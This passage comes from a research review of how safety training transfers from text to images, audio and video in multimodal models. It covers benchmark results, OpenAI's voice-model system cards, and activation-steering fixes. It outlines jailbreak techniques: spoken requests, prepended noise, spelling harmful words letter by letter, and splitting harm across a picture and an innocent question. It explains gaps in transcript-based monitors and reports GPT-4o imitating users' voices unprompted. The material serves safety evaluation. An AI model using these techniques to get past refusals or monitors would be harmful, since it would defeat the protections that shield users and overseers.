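The Qwen2-VL result is harder to reconcile with the idea that text training simply fails on pictures. The text data raised the score by almost 54 points, although Hu and colleagues emphasize the 11-point gap. Part of the increase may reflect general caution. Warnings account for about four-fifths of it, and VLSBench contains only harmful pairs, so a model that warned about everything would get a perfect score. Testing Qwen2-VL on harmless pairs with similar pictures and questions would show whether it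 had learned to recognize danger or just to warn more often.

VLSBench also seems difficult for reasons that have little to do with pictures. Hu and colleagues replaced the pictures in 200 of its questions with written captions and gave the questions to two text-only models. Qwen2.5-7B answered 22.0% of them safely, and Llama 3.1 8B answered 33.5% safely. Both models mostly missed the danger even though they had all the information in words, apart from whatever the captions left out.

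This suggests that training on blunt questions such as "how do I forge a prescription?" doesn't teach a model to notice harm split between a description and an innocent question, even when both are text. The gap on VLSBench may therefore come partly from the switch to images and partly from the need to infer harm from the two parts together. Researchers could separate these causes by training a model on text examples split this way, then testing it with pictures.

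When Hu and colleagues told LLaVA-1.5-7B to analyse the picture and consider whether the request was safe before answering, its score rose surprisingly far, to 44.5% on a sample of 500 items. The best training method they tried on this model reached 35.5% on the full set. The model could apparently recognize many of the dangers, but only did so when told to look for them.

### SEA's stand-ins for pictures

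If text alone is not enough and suitable pictures are expensive, a developer could make substitutes. SEA (Synthetic Embedding augmented safety Alignment) creates synthetic embeddings, the continuous vectors that an image encoder would normally pass to the connector, without producing an actual picture. Lu and colleagues reasoned that a training example of a bomb doesn't need to look like one to a person, as long as its vectors represent a bomb to the model.

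The method starts from a written example, such as "How do I forge a prescription?" with a refusal as the answer.

1. GPT-4o-mini finds the harmful phrase and classifies it as an activity or a product. It replaces the phrase in the question with "this activity" or "this product", and for an activity it also writes a short sentence describing someone doing it.
2. The image encoder processes a blank image, which gives a starting set of vectors E. The software then adjusts E, keeping all the model's weights fixed, until the model describes the supposed image with the harmful phrase or sentence. A second question, about the image's style, adds variety.
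3. The finished vectors go where a picture's vectors would go, next to the neutral question. The developer trains the model to give the original refusal.

In the second step the software minimizes

L(E) = −½ [log P(y₁ | x₁, C(E)) + log P(y₂ | x₂, C(E))]

Here C is the connector, x₁ and x₂ are the questions about content and style, and y₁ and y₂ are the desired answers. The loss falls as the model becomes more likely to give those answers. Unlike in ordinary training, the input changes and the model stays the same.

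Making each embedding for LLaVA-1.5-7B took about 24 seconds on one RTX 3090, so 3,000 would take about 20 hours. Lu and colleagues then checked the embeddings by asking about their content with different wording. LLaVA identified the content correctly 87.8% of the time and Qwen2-VL 69.5%, so a fair number of the Qwen2-VL embeddings worked only with the original wording.

Lu and colleagues suggest that SEA beat VLGuard on pictures because models sometimes misread real photographs, whereas SEA optimizes each embedding so that the model understands it. However, supervised fine-tuning with SEA lowered the score on MME, a test of general picture understanding, from 1,486 to 1,114. Text training lowered it almost as much, to 1,157. Preference training with SEA gave a higher MME score, 1,463, but 23.2% of attacks that combined a scene and a phrase still succeeded.

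To test video, Lu and colleagues converted MM-SafetyBench requests into short clips. Some show a generated scene, some show the harmful phrase one word at a time, and some show a scene followed by the whole phrase. After text training, attacks on Qwen2-VL-7B succeeded 4.4% of the time with the scene clips, 12.5% with the word-by-word clips and 13.5% with the combined clips. With SEA, the success rate was at most 0.3% for every type of clip. The audio model Qwen2-Audio also did better with SEA than with text training.

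The paper gives inconsistent video figures for the original model. One table lists attack success rates of 20.2%, 40.7% and 71.1% for the three kinds of clip, and another lists 64.4%, 71.1% and 69.2%. In both tables, more than two-thirds of the attacks with a scene and a phrase succeeded before training, so text-only training helped a lot there. Qwen2-VL-7B also gained far more from text-only training than LLaVA did on VLSBench. How well text training carries over seems to depend heavily on the model, though neither paper explains why.

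SEA's advantage over text training may come partly from the wording of its training questions. They begin "The image shows an activity" or "The image shows a product", much like the questions in MM-SafetyBench. A model could learn that this opening, followed by a vague request for instructions, usually calls for a refusal. Training on the same questions with a blank image would show how much the embeddings add. VLSBench would be a harder test because its questions are more varied.

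The method also relies on the continuous vectors of an adapter-based design, so it would need changes before it could work on Chameleon.

### Studies of newer models

Newer tests still have some form of leakage. In *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) audited five image-safety benchmarks and found that in all five, a detector could use the image alone to help tell harmful items from harmless ones. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful item above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing. On VLGuard, a detector using only simple colour statistics, with no language model, scored 0.989.

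This matters for the earlier comparisons because both used training images from VLGuard. A model fine-tuned on VLGuard could learn to refuse images that look a certain way, without connecting the image to the question. This might help it refuse other harmful images, but it would probably also make it needlessly refuse harmless ones.

Zhang and colleagues paired each of 198 photographs with one harmless and one harmful question, so that a detector could not identify the harmful one from the picture alone. However, the wording of the questions then revealed too much about which were harmful. On Qwen3-VL-8B, an adapter-based model, a detector given the question and a plain grey image scored 0.9645, while one given the real photograph scored 0.9390. Removing every pair that contained a word from a list of hazard terms didn't help, so a keyword check is not enough to rule out leakage.

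Zhang and colleagues addressed this by building groups of four image-request pairs. Each group has a safe scene and a hazardous one, each paired with a request to describe it and a request to act. For example, asking how to serve a dish is unsafe only if the food in the picture has spoiled, while asking for a description is safe either way. A rule based only on the picture or only on the words can identify the unsafe case in at most half the groups. The researchers used the groups to test detectors that read the model's internal activations, but the groups would also suit a comparison of text-only and image-text training, and would show whether a model had merely become more cautious.

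*ContraSafe-VL* (2026) applies a similar idea to training data. It pairs the same text with a safe image and a risky one, so the right answer changes only because of the image.

Current adapter-based models still have the basic weakness. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* tested Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-12B and found that they reliably refused openly harmful text but often did not refuse risky combinations of picture and text. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) found a similar contrast inside several models, reporting 48 to 130 neurons per model linked to refusing harmful text and at most nine linked to refusing harmful images. Both studies examined finished models, so they cannot show what more text training would have achieved.

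The closest 2026 training study is only a partial replication. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used SafeLM-1.7B, a text-only model whose original training included safety material, as a teacher for the adapter-based Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which had already been safety-trained on VLGuard. The student model wrote answers to text prompts, and training moved its probabilities for each token towards the teacher's.

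Before any further training, attacks never succeeded against either this student or a version trained only on VLGuard. Shang and colleagues then fine-tuned both on ScienceQA, which contains science questions unrelated to safety. The attack success rate rose to 33.3% for the VLGuard-only version but only 8.8% for the student with the text teacher. Text-based training can apparently help safety learned from images survive later changes to the model.

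The student was also trained on more VLGuard data and general picture questions, which could by themselves account for some of its added stability. The harmful requests also came from VLGuard, so this experiment provides little evidence about unfamiliar pictures or questions without leakage.

Text-only training has also had some success with monitors. *SEA-Guard* (2026), a safety classifier for Southeast Asia unrelated to the SEA method, had no safety training on images. It still beat competing models in six of seven image-and-text settings. Its largest version uses Gemma 3, an adapter-based model.

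Two of the monitor's smaller versions did especially well on the household-task part of MSSBench, a benchmark that pairs the same instruction with safe and unsafe scenes. Because the instruction is the same in both cases, the monitor must have used the images to tell them apart. But Zhang and colleagues found that each image in MSSBench keeps the same label whatever the request, so the monitor could have done well from the image alone.

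The direct evidence on shared-vocabulary models comes from *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* (Rando, Korevaar and colleagues, 2024). A defence trained only on text cut the success rate of adversarial images against Chameleon from about 70% to under 4%, though the harmful requests themselves were in words.

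## Spoken requests, from Qwen-Audio to GPT-Live

In 2024, several audio models complied with harmful questions far more often when the questions were spoken than when they were typed. This happened even though a spoken request usually contains the same words as a typed one, which should help text-based safety training carry over better to speech than to images. OpenAI's newer voice models do much better in the company's own tests, but the latest of those tests compare one voice model with another, so they provide little evidence of how much safety carries over from text.

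### The Qwen-Audio comparison

Qwen-Audio and Qwen2-Audio are adapter-based models from Alibaba that accept recordings and answer in text. In *Audio Is the Achilles' Heel* (2024), Yang, Qu and colleagues at Monash University compared both with Qwen-7B-Chat, the safety-trained text model they identify as the backbone. (A different team built LLM-Codec.) The Monash team took 350 harmful questions in seven categories, made spoken versions with Google's text-to-speech software, and used three formats.

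1. Plain text: the model receives only the written question.
2. Framed text: a written message presents the question as the content of a recording and asks for detailed steps, but there is no recording.
3. Speech: the model receives the recording and the same written request for detailed steps.

Yang and colleagues put every question to each model five times, used the classifier Llama Guard 3 to judge the answers, and averaged three runs of the whole experiment. They calculated two attack success rates:

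rate per attempt = harmful answers ÷ all answers

rate per question = questions with at least one harmful answer in five tries ÷ all questions

Each cell below gives the rate per attempt, then the rate per question.

| Format | Qwen-7B-Chat | Qwen-Audio | Qwen2-Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 2.17% / 8.10% | 7.47% / 19.71% | 6.59% / 20.95% |
| Framed text | 7.09% / 21.81% | 19.49% / 44.00% | 10.93% / 28.48% |
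| Speech | – | 56.65% / 77.24% | 28.11% / 56.67% |

The text model failed on fewer than 8% of attempts in both written formats. Its failure rate on framed text was 7.09% per attempt and 21.81% per question, compared with 28.11% and 56.67% for Qwen2-Audio on speech. The per-question rates are higher because the model has five chances to fail on each question, so they should not be compared with the per-attempt rates.

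Qwen2-Audio's failures were also unevenly spread. If every answer to a spoken question had the same independent 28.11% chance of being harmful, the rate per question would have been

1 − (1 − 0.2811)⁵ ≈ 81%

The actual rate was much lower, so the harmful answers must have clustered on certain questions. On the other questions, a user who gets a safe answer and asks again has a lower chance of getting a harmful one than the overall rate per attempt.

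### Safety lost in training and safety that doesn't reach speech

An audio model can do worse than its text backbone for two reasons. Audio training may have damaged the refusals that the backbone had, in which case the model will also do worse on text. Or the refusals may still work on text but fail when the question arrives as sound. The framed text makes it possible to estimate each effect, since its wording closely matches that of the spoken format:

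loss during audio training = audio model on framed text − text model on framed text

gap on speech = audio model on speech − audio model on framed text

For Qwen2-Audio, the loss was 3.84 points per attempt and the gap was 17.18 points, so about four-fifths of the increase appeared only when requests were spoken. For Qwen-Audio, the loss was 12.40 points and the gap was 37.16 points, so the switch to speech accounted for about three-quarters of the increase. Measured per question, the loss accounted for more of Qwen-Audio's increase, about 40%.

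A developer could reduce the loss of refusals by including written refusals in the audio training, but closing the gap on speech probably requires spoken examples, or software that transcribes the question before the model answers it. The estimate of the loss assumes that both audio models started from the safety-trained version of the text model. If Alibaba started from an earlier version without that training, the audio models did not lose those refusals, because they never had them.

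Part of the gap may come from the presence of any recording. When Yang and colleagues sent typed questions with 2 to 14 seconds of silence or random noise, Qwen-Audio's rate per question changed by up to 32.58 points. Random noise affected all four open models, while silence had a marked effect only on the two from Alibaba. The questions were in plain text, so failure to recognize harmful speech cannot explain those changes. A fourth format, framed text with a silent recording, would have separated the effect of the spoken harmful question from the effect of any audio.

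Qwen-Audio's safety scores also somewhat overstate how safe it is. Most of Qwen2-Audio's safe answers were explicit refusals beginning with words such as "I'm sorry". Qwen-Audio's safe answers tended to begin the same way as its harmful ones, which Yang and colleagues take as a sign that the model was trying to answer and often went off topic. They saw the same pattern in two other open audio models, SALMONN-7B and SALMONN-13B, whose rates on speech were 52.06% and 68.76% per attempt. The SALMONN results can't show whether text-based safety training carries over, because the models' text backbones had none.

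Spoken attacks on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro succeeded in 0.44% of attempts. Yang and colleagues suggest that training the model on several modalities from the start helped, although they could not verify this, and they note that Google also runs a safety filter. The refusals could therefore have come from the model or from the surrounding system. The low rate also applied only to plain speech. On another set of requests, attacks succeeded 70.67% of the time when the researchers used a recording that spelled out the harmful words letter by letter and asked the model in writing to join the letters.

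### A request with nothing typed

Qwen2-Audio did better in a test where the whole request was spoken. Lu and colleagues, whose SEA method trains models on synthetic stand-ins for pictures and sounds, built an audio version of MM-SafetyBench using Microsoft's text-to-speech software. It covers eight kinds of harm, from fraud to physical injury. The table shows attack success rates before any SEA training, as judged by GPT-4o-mini.

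| Model | All written | All spoken | Key phrase spoken | Noise, then key phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio | 12.20% | 47.24% | 47.14% | 58.55% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 14.66% | 7.70% | 24.06% | 34.31% |

In the "all spoken" format, the user types nothing. In the last two formats, the recording contains only the harmful phrase, and a written instruction refers to it indirectly, for example by asking for steps to carry out the activity in the audio. The noise is three seconds of hiss before the phrase.

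Qwen2-Audio's rate roughly halved when the whole request was spoken, but more than doubled in the Monash experiment. The studies used different questions and judges, so their percentages shouldn't be compared directly. However, the Monash researchers always added a written request for detailed steps, and the closest match in the SEA benchmark, a spoken phrase with a written instruction, also produced a higher rate than text did. Qwen2-Audio may have had more trouble combining harmful speech with a written instruction to comply than recognizing the speech as harmful. This would be the same weakness that image models showed when a picture and an innocent question were harmful only together.

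That explanation doesn't work for Qwen-Audio, whose rate nearly quadrupled even when nothing was typed. Qwen2-Audio may also have misunderstood some of the recordings, which would lower its rate without making it safer. For a related reason, Lu and colleagues discarded the "all spoken" results for both SALMONN models, which merely repeated what they heard.

White noise made every model tested less safe. Lu and colleagues think the noise may act as interference or hide the harmful phrase later in the recording. Either way, tests with clean synthetic speech probably underestimate the risk when someone talks to a model by phone on a noisy street.

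### GPT-4o and written tests read aloud

Many commercial voice products avoided the problem at first. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) explains that the original ChatGPT Voice was a cascade of three models. One transcribed the user's speech, a language model answered the transcript, and a third read the answer aloud. Text-based safety training did not have to carry over to audio, because the language model received only text. However, this design slowed conversation and lost information between models.

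Advanced Voice Mode, which followed, used GPT-4o to process and generate sound directly. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) describes the model as a single network for text, audio and images. OpenAI tested its safety in audio by converting existing written safety tests to speech and running a classifier on transcripts of the spoken answers. GPT-4o avoided unsafe answers at a rate of 0.99 in text and 1.0 in audio. It also avoided needless refusals slightly more often in audio, at 0.91 compared with 0.89, so its safety on speech did not come from refusing more harmless requests.

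OpenAI concluded that its training against harmful text had carried over to audio output. This is good evidence that GPT-4o refused openly harmful speech about as reliably as openly harmful text. It is weaker evidence that text training alone was responsible, because OpenAI also trained the model on audio examples after its initial training, and the card does not give the number of those examples that involved refusals.

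The test also covered little of what makes speech different from text. It used synthetic voices, which OpenAI acknowledged might not reflect the intonation, background noise and overlapping voices of real use. In a separate test, the model's safety behaviour stayed the same across 27 English voice samples from speakers in a wide range of countries. But OpenAI also had anecdotal evidence that echoes, noise, poor recordings and interruptions made the model less safe, though it published no figures.

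### How OpenAI trained and attacked GPT-Live

OpenAI launched GPT-Live-1 and GPT-Live-1 mini in ChatGPT on 8 July 2026. Both are full-duplex, so they can listen and speak at the same time, whereas Advanced Voice Mode had to wait for the user to stop speaking. They can also pass difficult questions to a separate model, initially GPT-5.5, and continue the conversation while it works.

OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) says the company trained both models to respond safely, using the same infrastructure as for its flagship models. The launch announcement also mentions dedicated safety training in key risk areas. Neither document says how much of this training used text and how much used speech. GPT-Live's results therefore show how well OpenAI's whole training process works on speech, but not whether text-based training alone would have been enough.

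A further complication is that GPT-Live passes some questions to another model, whose safety training then shapes the answers. OpenAI left this feature on during the evaluations, which matches what users get, so some safe answers may be due more to GPT-5.5 than to the voice model.

Red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave, began before GPT-Live had any safety training. Internal and external testers worked in several languages without system-level protections, then carried out two more rounds as OpenAI improved the safeguards. Their tests included scams, impersonation, requests to identify speakers, childlike voices and altered audio.

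The early tests led OpenAI to concentrate on sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm. The model complied with OpenAI's policies on voice cloning and impersonation without safety training, which shows that a model can behave acceptably without having learned to refuse. It may be unable to do what the tester asks, or its ordinary training may have made it very likely to use its own voice.

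Testing a model before and after safety training can measure what the training adds. OpenAI says the later rounds confirmed that its safeguards were robust, but it published no success rates for any round.

### Real and synthetic speech

The figures OpenAI did publish come from two new sets of prompts. One uses recordings from people who agreed to share their voice conversations. For the other, OpenAI generated difficult requests from its safety policies and converted them to speech. Both sets concentrate on cases that earlier models handled badly, so the scores don't estimate how often GPT-Live fails in everyday use.

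Each cell shows the score of the matching Advanced Voice Mode model, followed by that of its GPT-Live replacement. Higher is safer.

| Category | GPT-Live-1, real speech | GPT-Live-1, synthetic | Mini, real speech | Mini, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.96 → 0.97 | 0.76 → 0.97 | 0.97 → 0.95 | 0.85 → 0.95 |
| Gore | – | 0.61 → 0.97 | – | 0.80 → 0.96 |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 → 0.97 | 0.63 → 0.97 | 0.60 → 0.94 | 0.63 → 0.97 |
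| Hate | – | 0.87 → 1.00 | – | 0.82 → 0.98 |
| Mental health | 0.90 → 0.90 | 0.57 → 0.84 | 0.78 → 0.84 | 0.47 → 0.81 |
| Personal data | 0.96 → 0.96 | 0.90 → 0.97 | 0.95 → 0.95 | 0.79 → 0.97 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 → 0.82 | 0.72 → 0.91 | 0.78 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.89 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 → 0.96 | 0.72 → 0.98 | 0.81 → 0.92 | 0.71 → 0.96 |

The improvement on illicit behaviour is large in all four columns. Every score rose on synthetic speech. On real speech, two scores fell slightly: GPT-Live-1 dropped from 0.88 to 0.82 on emotional reliance, and the mini model dropped from 0.97 to 0.95 on sexual content. Neither decline was statistically significant.

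A result that isn't significant could be due to chance, but that doesn't mean nothing changed. OpenAI gives no sample sizes. If it had tested each model on 200 separate prompts about emotional reliance, the standard error of the difference would have been

√(0.88 × 0.12 ÷ 200 + 0.82 × 0.18 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.036

A six-point drop is about 1.7 standard errors, just short of the usual significance threshold of 1.96. With 400 prompts per model, the same drop would have been significant.

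The choice of real recordings also favours the new models, because OpenAI built the set around cases where Advanced Voice Mode was not yet giving ideal responses. A different model of equal quality would probably do somewhat better on such a set because it would fail on different prompts. The 23-point gain on illicit behaviour is too large to attribute confidently to this selection effect, but the effect could explain some of the smaller gains.

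GPT-Live-1's emotional reliance score rose by 19 points on synthetic speech and fell by 6 on real speech. OpenAI cautions that strong results on the synthetic prompts show that safety training carries over to clear, deliberately constructed risks, but that these results may not hold in actual use. Real conversations are often longer and more ambiguous, and some users keep pushing for an unsafe answer. For example, a synthetic prompt can express an unhealthy attachment to the assistant in a single sentence, while in real use the attachment may only become apparent over many harmless-looking exchanges.

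Only the synthetic set definitely tests how the model handles audio input. For the real recordings, OpenAI says it transcribed the audio, generated the model's response and then evaluated it, which does not make clear whether GPT-Live received the recording or the transcript. OpenAI's launch announcement calls the new tests "audio-native", which suggests that the model received the recording. If it received the transcript, the scores on real recordings would measure how it handles the words people say aloud, but not how it handles sound.

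Neither set includes scores for the same requests in typed form. OpenAI made that comparison for GPT-4o, and both scores were nearly perfect. On the 2026 synthetic prompts, the latest version of the larger Advanced Voice Mode model scored only 0.57 to 0.90. Harder prompts can evidently expose failures that the 2024 tests missed. OpenAI could test whether speech makes those failures more common by giving GPT-Live the same prompts in writing.

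### GPT-Live-1.1

Exame's *ChatGPT ganha voz de 'vovó' e promete entender melhor diferentes sotaques* (2026) reported that OpenAI began releasing GPT-Live-1.1 and a smaller version called Quip on 15 October 2026. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a separate system card for the update.

The safety results were apparently mixed. The Russian-language article *OpenAI представила ИИ-модель GPT-Live-1.1* (kv.by) reports that the new models mostly matched their predecessors but did worse on sensitive content, mental health, emotional reliance and violence, and that OpenAI intends to investigate why. *OpenAI abarata los agentes de voz que esperan en silencio* (Diario TI), relying on an analysis by the website i-SCOOP, reports that the version for outside developers improved on GPT-Live-1 in eight safety categories, while the version in ChatGPT got significantly worse in four.

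These accounts are second-hand and give no figures, so they can't show how serious the decline was. If they are right, emotional reliance has now got worse in two successive releases, so the July drop is a little harder to dismiss as chance. Because the versions differ, anyone reporting a safety score for "GPT-Live-1.1" also needs to specify which product the tester used.

### What a transcript leaves out

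A model that reliably refuses harmful requests may still need a monitor. For GPT-4o, OpenAI ran its existing moderation classifier on transcripts of the user's and the model's speech, and blocked the output in certain high-severity categories.

But a transcript of "I'm fine" is the same whether the speaker is cheerful or sobbing, and it won't show that someone in the background is telling the user what to say. Transcripts also leave out the model's tone. Red teamers who got GPT-4o to repeat false claims worried that listeners might find the claims more persuasive if the model spoke with emotion or emphasis.

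Spelled-out words pose a different problem. In the Monash attack on Gemini, a perfect transcript would have contained only separate letters, and the instruction to join them would have been in the written prompt. A filter searching for a dangerous word would miss it in both. A monitor that read the two together might identify the word, but it would need some of the same ability that made the attack possible.

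OpenAI allowed GPT-4o to name Abraham Lincoln when someone recited "four score and seven years ago", since the words alone give the answer. It trained the model not to identify a celebrity who says a random sentence, because then the only clue is the voice. The rate of correct refusals rose from 0.83 in an early version to 0.98 at release. A transcript monitor could catch some of the remaining failures, because a model that names a speaker that the words don't reveal has probably used the voice.

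Transcript checks are more likely to miss sound effects. OpenAI restricted erotic and violent speech in GPT-4o because hearing such content may be more evocative or harmful than reading it, and enforced the restriction by checking transcripts of users' requests. In a footnote, it acknowledged that these protections were not designed for nonverbal sounds such as moans, screams and gunshots, although there was some evidence that GPT-4o refused to produce sound effects more generally.

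The rule on erotic and violent speech also shows a limit of carrying text safety over to audio. A model could apply its policy for text perfectly to speech and still say something its developer considers unacceptable aloud.

### The voice classifier

OpenAI considered one of the gaps serious enough to build a monitor for it. In rare cases during testing, GPT-4o imitated the user's voice without being asked. In one recording, the model shouts "No!" and then continues in a voice similar to the tester's. OpenAI linked some of these cases to very short or inaudible messages, such as when a user coughed or used hands-free mode while driving. In the transcript, the imitation would look like an ordinary part of the answer.

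OpenAI dealt with this by using approved voices in all the model's audio training examples, which taught the model to keep to the voice it had been given. It also built a separate classifier that checks the voice while the model is speaking and blocks the output if the voice doesn't match the chosen one.

In internal tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation, a recall of 1.0. The tests included other approved voices, samples of human speech, and clips in which GPT-4o had copied a voice from the prompt. Precision, the share of alarms that were correct, was 0.96 for English and 0.95 for other languages.

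Precision depends on how common the problem is in the test. Suppose that half the English test conversations contained a deviation. For every 100 real deviations there would then have been about 4 false alarms among 100 normal conversations. If only one conversation in 1,000 contained a deviation in actual use, the same classifier would raise about 42 false alarms for each correct one:

999 × 0.042 ≈ 42

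OpenAI does not give the proportion in its test, so the true figure could be quite different. It acknowledged that its moderation might disconnect more non-English conversations than necessary, and treated this as a product quality problem. Some unnecessary disconnections may be acceptable when the failure being prevented is rare but serious, such as voice imitation.

### Live checks and what they read

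GPT-Live makes monitoring harder because the conversation does not pause for checks. A text service can hold back an answer until a classifier has finished checking it, but in a live call the user may already have heard the first few words. At 150 words a minute, the user hears five words before a check running two seconds behind can block them.

OpenAI describes a system that checks the user's speech and the model's output during the conversation. If it detects something potentially unsafe, it can steer the response, interrupt it, play a spoken safety message or show support resources as text. In higher-risk cases it can end the call. Automated monitors for conversations about biological and chemical risks can also cut off a call or make the service worse for people who repeatedly abuse it.

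The table lists what OpenAI's documents reveal about the input to each check.

| Check | Model | What it reads |
|---|---|---|
| Moderation of requests and answers | GPT-4o | Transcripts of both |
| Filter for erotic and violent requests | GPT-4o | Transcript of the request |
| Voice classifier | GPT-4o | Generated audio |
| Filter for music in the output | GPT-4o | Not stated |
| Live checks on requests and answers | GPT-Live | Not stated |
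| Biological and chemical monitors | GPT-Live | Not stated |
| Safeguards against imitating a real person | GPT-Live | Not stated |

The music filter can only catch a tune without words if it uses the sound itself. For GPT-Live, OpenAI says the same monitoring infrastructure covers its text and voice models, and that it added some safeguards specifically for voice. This suggests a mix of transcript and audio checks, but doesn't show which of them would detect a scream, a copied voice or a change of tone. It is also unclear from the card whether the live checks were running during the evaluations on real and synthetic speech.

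An outside tester could partly test this with pairs of recordings that use the same words but sound different, such as a calm voice and a distressed one. If the system consistently ended one call and not the other, something in it would have to be responding to the audio. The tester would still need to separate the monitor's decision from the model's own reaction, which may be impossible without OpenAI's logs.

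## How refusal learned from text works inside the model on other inputs

Models often answer a harmful request in a picture or recording even though they would refuse it in writing. They may fail to recognize the harm, or recognize it without refusing. Researchers can look for the cause in open models by examining activations, the vectors that each layer computes for each token. In the models they have tested, refusal depends on much the same direction in the activations for every kind of input, but pictures and sound shift the activations in ways that make that direction less reliable. Adjusting the activations restores many of these refusals, though most of the studies measured only some of the side effects.

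### The refusal direction

To find a refusal direction, researchers run written requests through a model and record one layer's activation at the last token of the input, just before the model answers. They sort the requests by what the model did, average the activations in each group and subtract:

r = mean activation when the model refuses − mean activation when it complies

For a new input with activation h, the projection onto this direction is

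p = h · r / ‖r‖

The projection measures how far h extends along r. A high value predicts that the model will refuse rather than answer, and a simple threshold is halfway between the average for refusals and the average for answers. Each layer has its own direction, and these directions usually become stable only in the middle or late layers.

The evidence that the direction helps cause refusal, and doesn't just predict it, comes from experiments that change the model's activations. According to *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, earlier work found that suppressing the direction stops text models from refusing, while adding it makes them refuse. In *Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction*, a team from Harbin Institute of Technology and Huawei added the direction to the activations of Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, a model that accepts text,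 images and audio. The average attack success rate fell from 65.7% to 3.3%. But accuracy on OmniBench, a test that requires combining a picture with a sound, also fell, from 32.4% to 15.0%, which the team attributes to the model refusing harmless questions.

The choice of examples also affects the result. The Harbin team compared harmful requests that the model refused with harmful requests that it answered. A well-trained model answers few harmful requests, so the average for the answered ones may rest on a small sample. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions*, by a team at the University of Trento, compared refused harmful requests with ordinary requests that the model answered. Both kinds are plentiful, but the resulting direction may partly reflect differences in topic.

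### Poor alignment where refusal begins

An early explanation for unsafe answers to pictures was that picture activations are in the wrong part of activation space when they reach the layers that trigger refusal. In *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*, Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024) paired 20,531 harmful pictures with captions and tested three adapter-based models. Qwen-VL-Chat avoided a harmful response to 86.9% of the captions about guns but only 5.7% of the gun pictures. Its text backbone scored 86.4% on the same captions, so training on images had barely changed its safety on text.

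To find where refusal starts, Xu and colleagues converted the last token's activation at each layer j into probabilities for the next word. They then calculated how much each word w had gained since the previous layer:

Dⱼ(w) = log [Pⱼ(w) / Pⱼ₋₁(w)]

Xu and colleagues treated the first layer where an apologetic word such as "sorry" rose in probability more than any other word as the start of refusal. In the layers this method identified, the last token also drew most heavily on the harmful words in the input. When they blocked that connection in groups of five layers, refusals fell most if the group included those layers.

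The prompt included an instruction to answer "Sorry but I cannot" if the input was harmful. The method may therefore locate where a model follows this instruction, which may not be where its safety training takes effect. The blocking test used the same kind of input, so it doesn't fully distinguish between the two.

Xu and colleagues then compared the activations for each picture and its caption using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. They concluded that the two were poorly aligned in the layers where refusal begins. In those layers, the activations for a picture of a gun were not similar enough to those for text about a gun. Weaker recognition may explain some of the gap, because the caption names the object outright while the model has to recognize it in the picture.

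Xu and colleagues propose a fix called text-guided alignment, which changes how a developer connects an image encoder to a text backbone. For each training picture, the method retrieves related text and uses it to guide the picture's activations. The aim is to give pictures and text with the same meaning similar activations in the layers that matter for refusal. They report that text safety carried over to images without any safety training on images, and that the model kept its general performance. The drawback is that developers have to build the method into training.

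### A shared direction and a growing drift

The Harbin team's results suggest that a finished model already has much of what it needs to refuse harmful requests that aren't in text. The team tested Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, MiniCPM-o-4.5 and Qwen3-Omni-30B on Omni-SafetyBench, which presents the same harmful requests as text, images, audio, video and combinations of these. They calculated a separate refusal direction for each form of input. The directions were highly similar, especially in the final layer, whereas unrelated directions in a space with so many dimensions would be almost perpendicular.

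This is compatible with the poor alignment that Xu and colleagues found. They compared the whole activation for a picture with that for its caption, while the Harbin team compared the difference in activations between refused and answered pictures with the same difference for texts. Picture activations can be far from text activations even if refused and answered inputs separate along the same direction in both.

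To measure the distance, the Harbin team used pairs of inputs with the same meaning and averaged the change:

g₀ = mean of [h(request in another form) − h(request as text)]

They then removed any part of the change that lay along the refusal direction:

g = g₀ − (g₀ · r / ‖r‖²) r

The result, g, is the modality drift. It is perpendicular to r, so it captures what changes with the form of the input, excluding any direct movement towards or away from refusal.

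In the team's plot for MiniCPM-o-4.5, requests made only of images drifted furthest. In all three models, harmful inputs with more drift were harder to sort into refused and answered by their projections, and the attack success rate was higher. That is only a correlation, since an image could also make a request harder to understand. The team therefore subtracted some of the drift directly:

h′ = h − λg

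The attack success rate generally fell as λ rose. Large values of λ also made the models worse at ordinary tasks, presumably by removing information they needed about the picture or sound.

Subtracting g can't change the projection in the same layer, because g is perpendicular to r. The projection rises in later layers, which take the corrected activations as input. It rose much more for harmful inputs than for harmless ones, and most for harmful requests that the model had originally answered. This is good evidence that these models could recognize much of the harm and that drift was interfering.

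### A toy example

The following numbers are invented and treat the shift as a single number. Suppose a model refuses whenever the projection is at least 1.0.

1. A harmful request in text scores 2.0, so the model refuses.
2. The same request in a picture shifts the score by −1.4, to 0.6, so the model answers.
3. The developer has measured an average shift of −1.4 across many pictures. Removing it gives 0.6 + 1.4 = 2.0, and the model refuses again.

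The correction is perfect only because this picture's shift equals the average. If another picture shifts the same request's score by −2.6, the corrected score is 2.0 − 2.6 + 1.4 = 0.8, and the model still answers. A harmless request might score 0.3 in text and shift by only −0.5 in a picture. After correction it scores 0.3 − 0.5 + 1.4 = 1.2, and the model wrongly refuses.

The example is closest to ShiftDC, a 2025 method that removes the part of the shift along the refusal direction. The Harbin team's correction is perpendicular to that direction and takes effect through later layers. The Trento team found the opposite shift, in which the activations of both safe and unsafe pictures moved towards refusal.

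### ReGap: correcting the drift

The Harbin team turned its finding into a method called ReGap, which adjusts the strength of the correction for each input.

1. The software runs the input partway through the model, once normally and once after subtracting a little of the drift (λ = 0.1).
2. It measures how much the projection rises at a chosen later layer.
3. If the rise exceeds a threshold, the software uses a stronger correction for the final run. Otherwise it uses a weaker one.

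ReGap doesn't change the model's weights, and it applies its correction only while the model processes the input. The table shows attack success rates before and after ReGap on Omni-SafetyBench and MM-SafetyBench, followed by accuracy on OmniBench.
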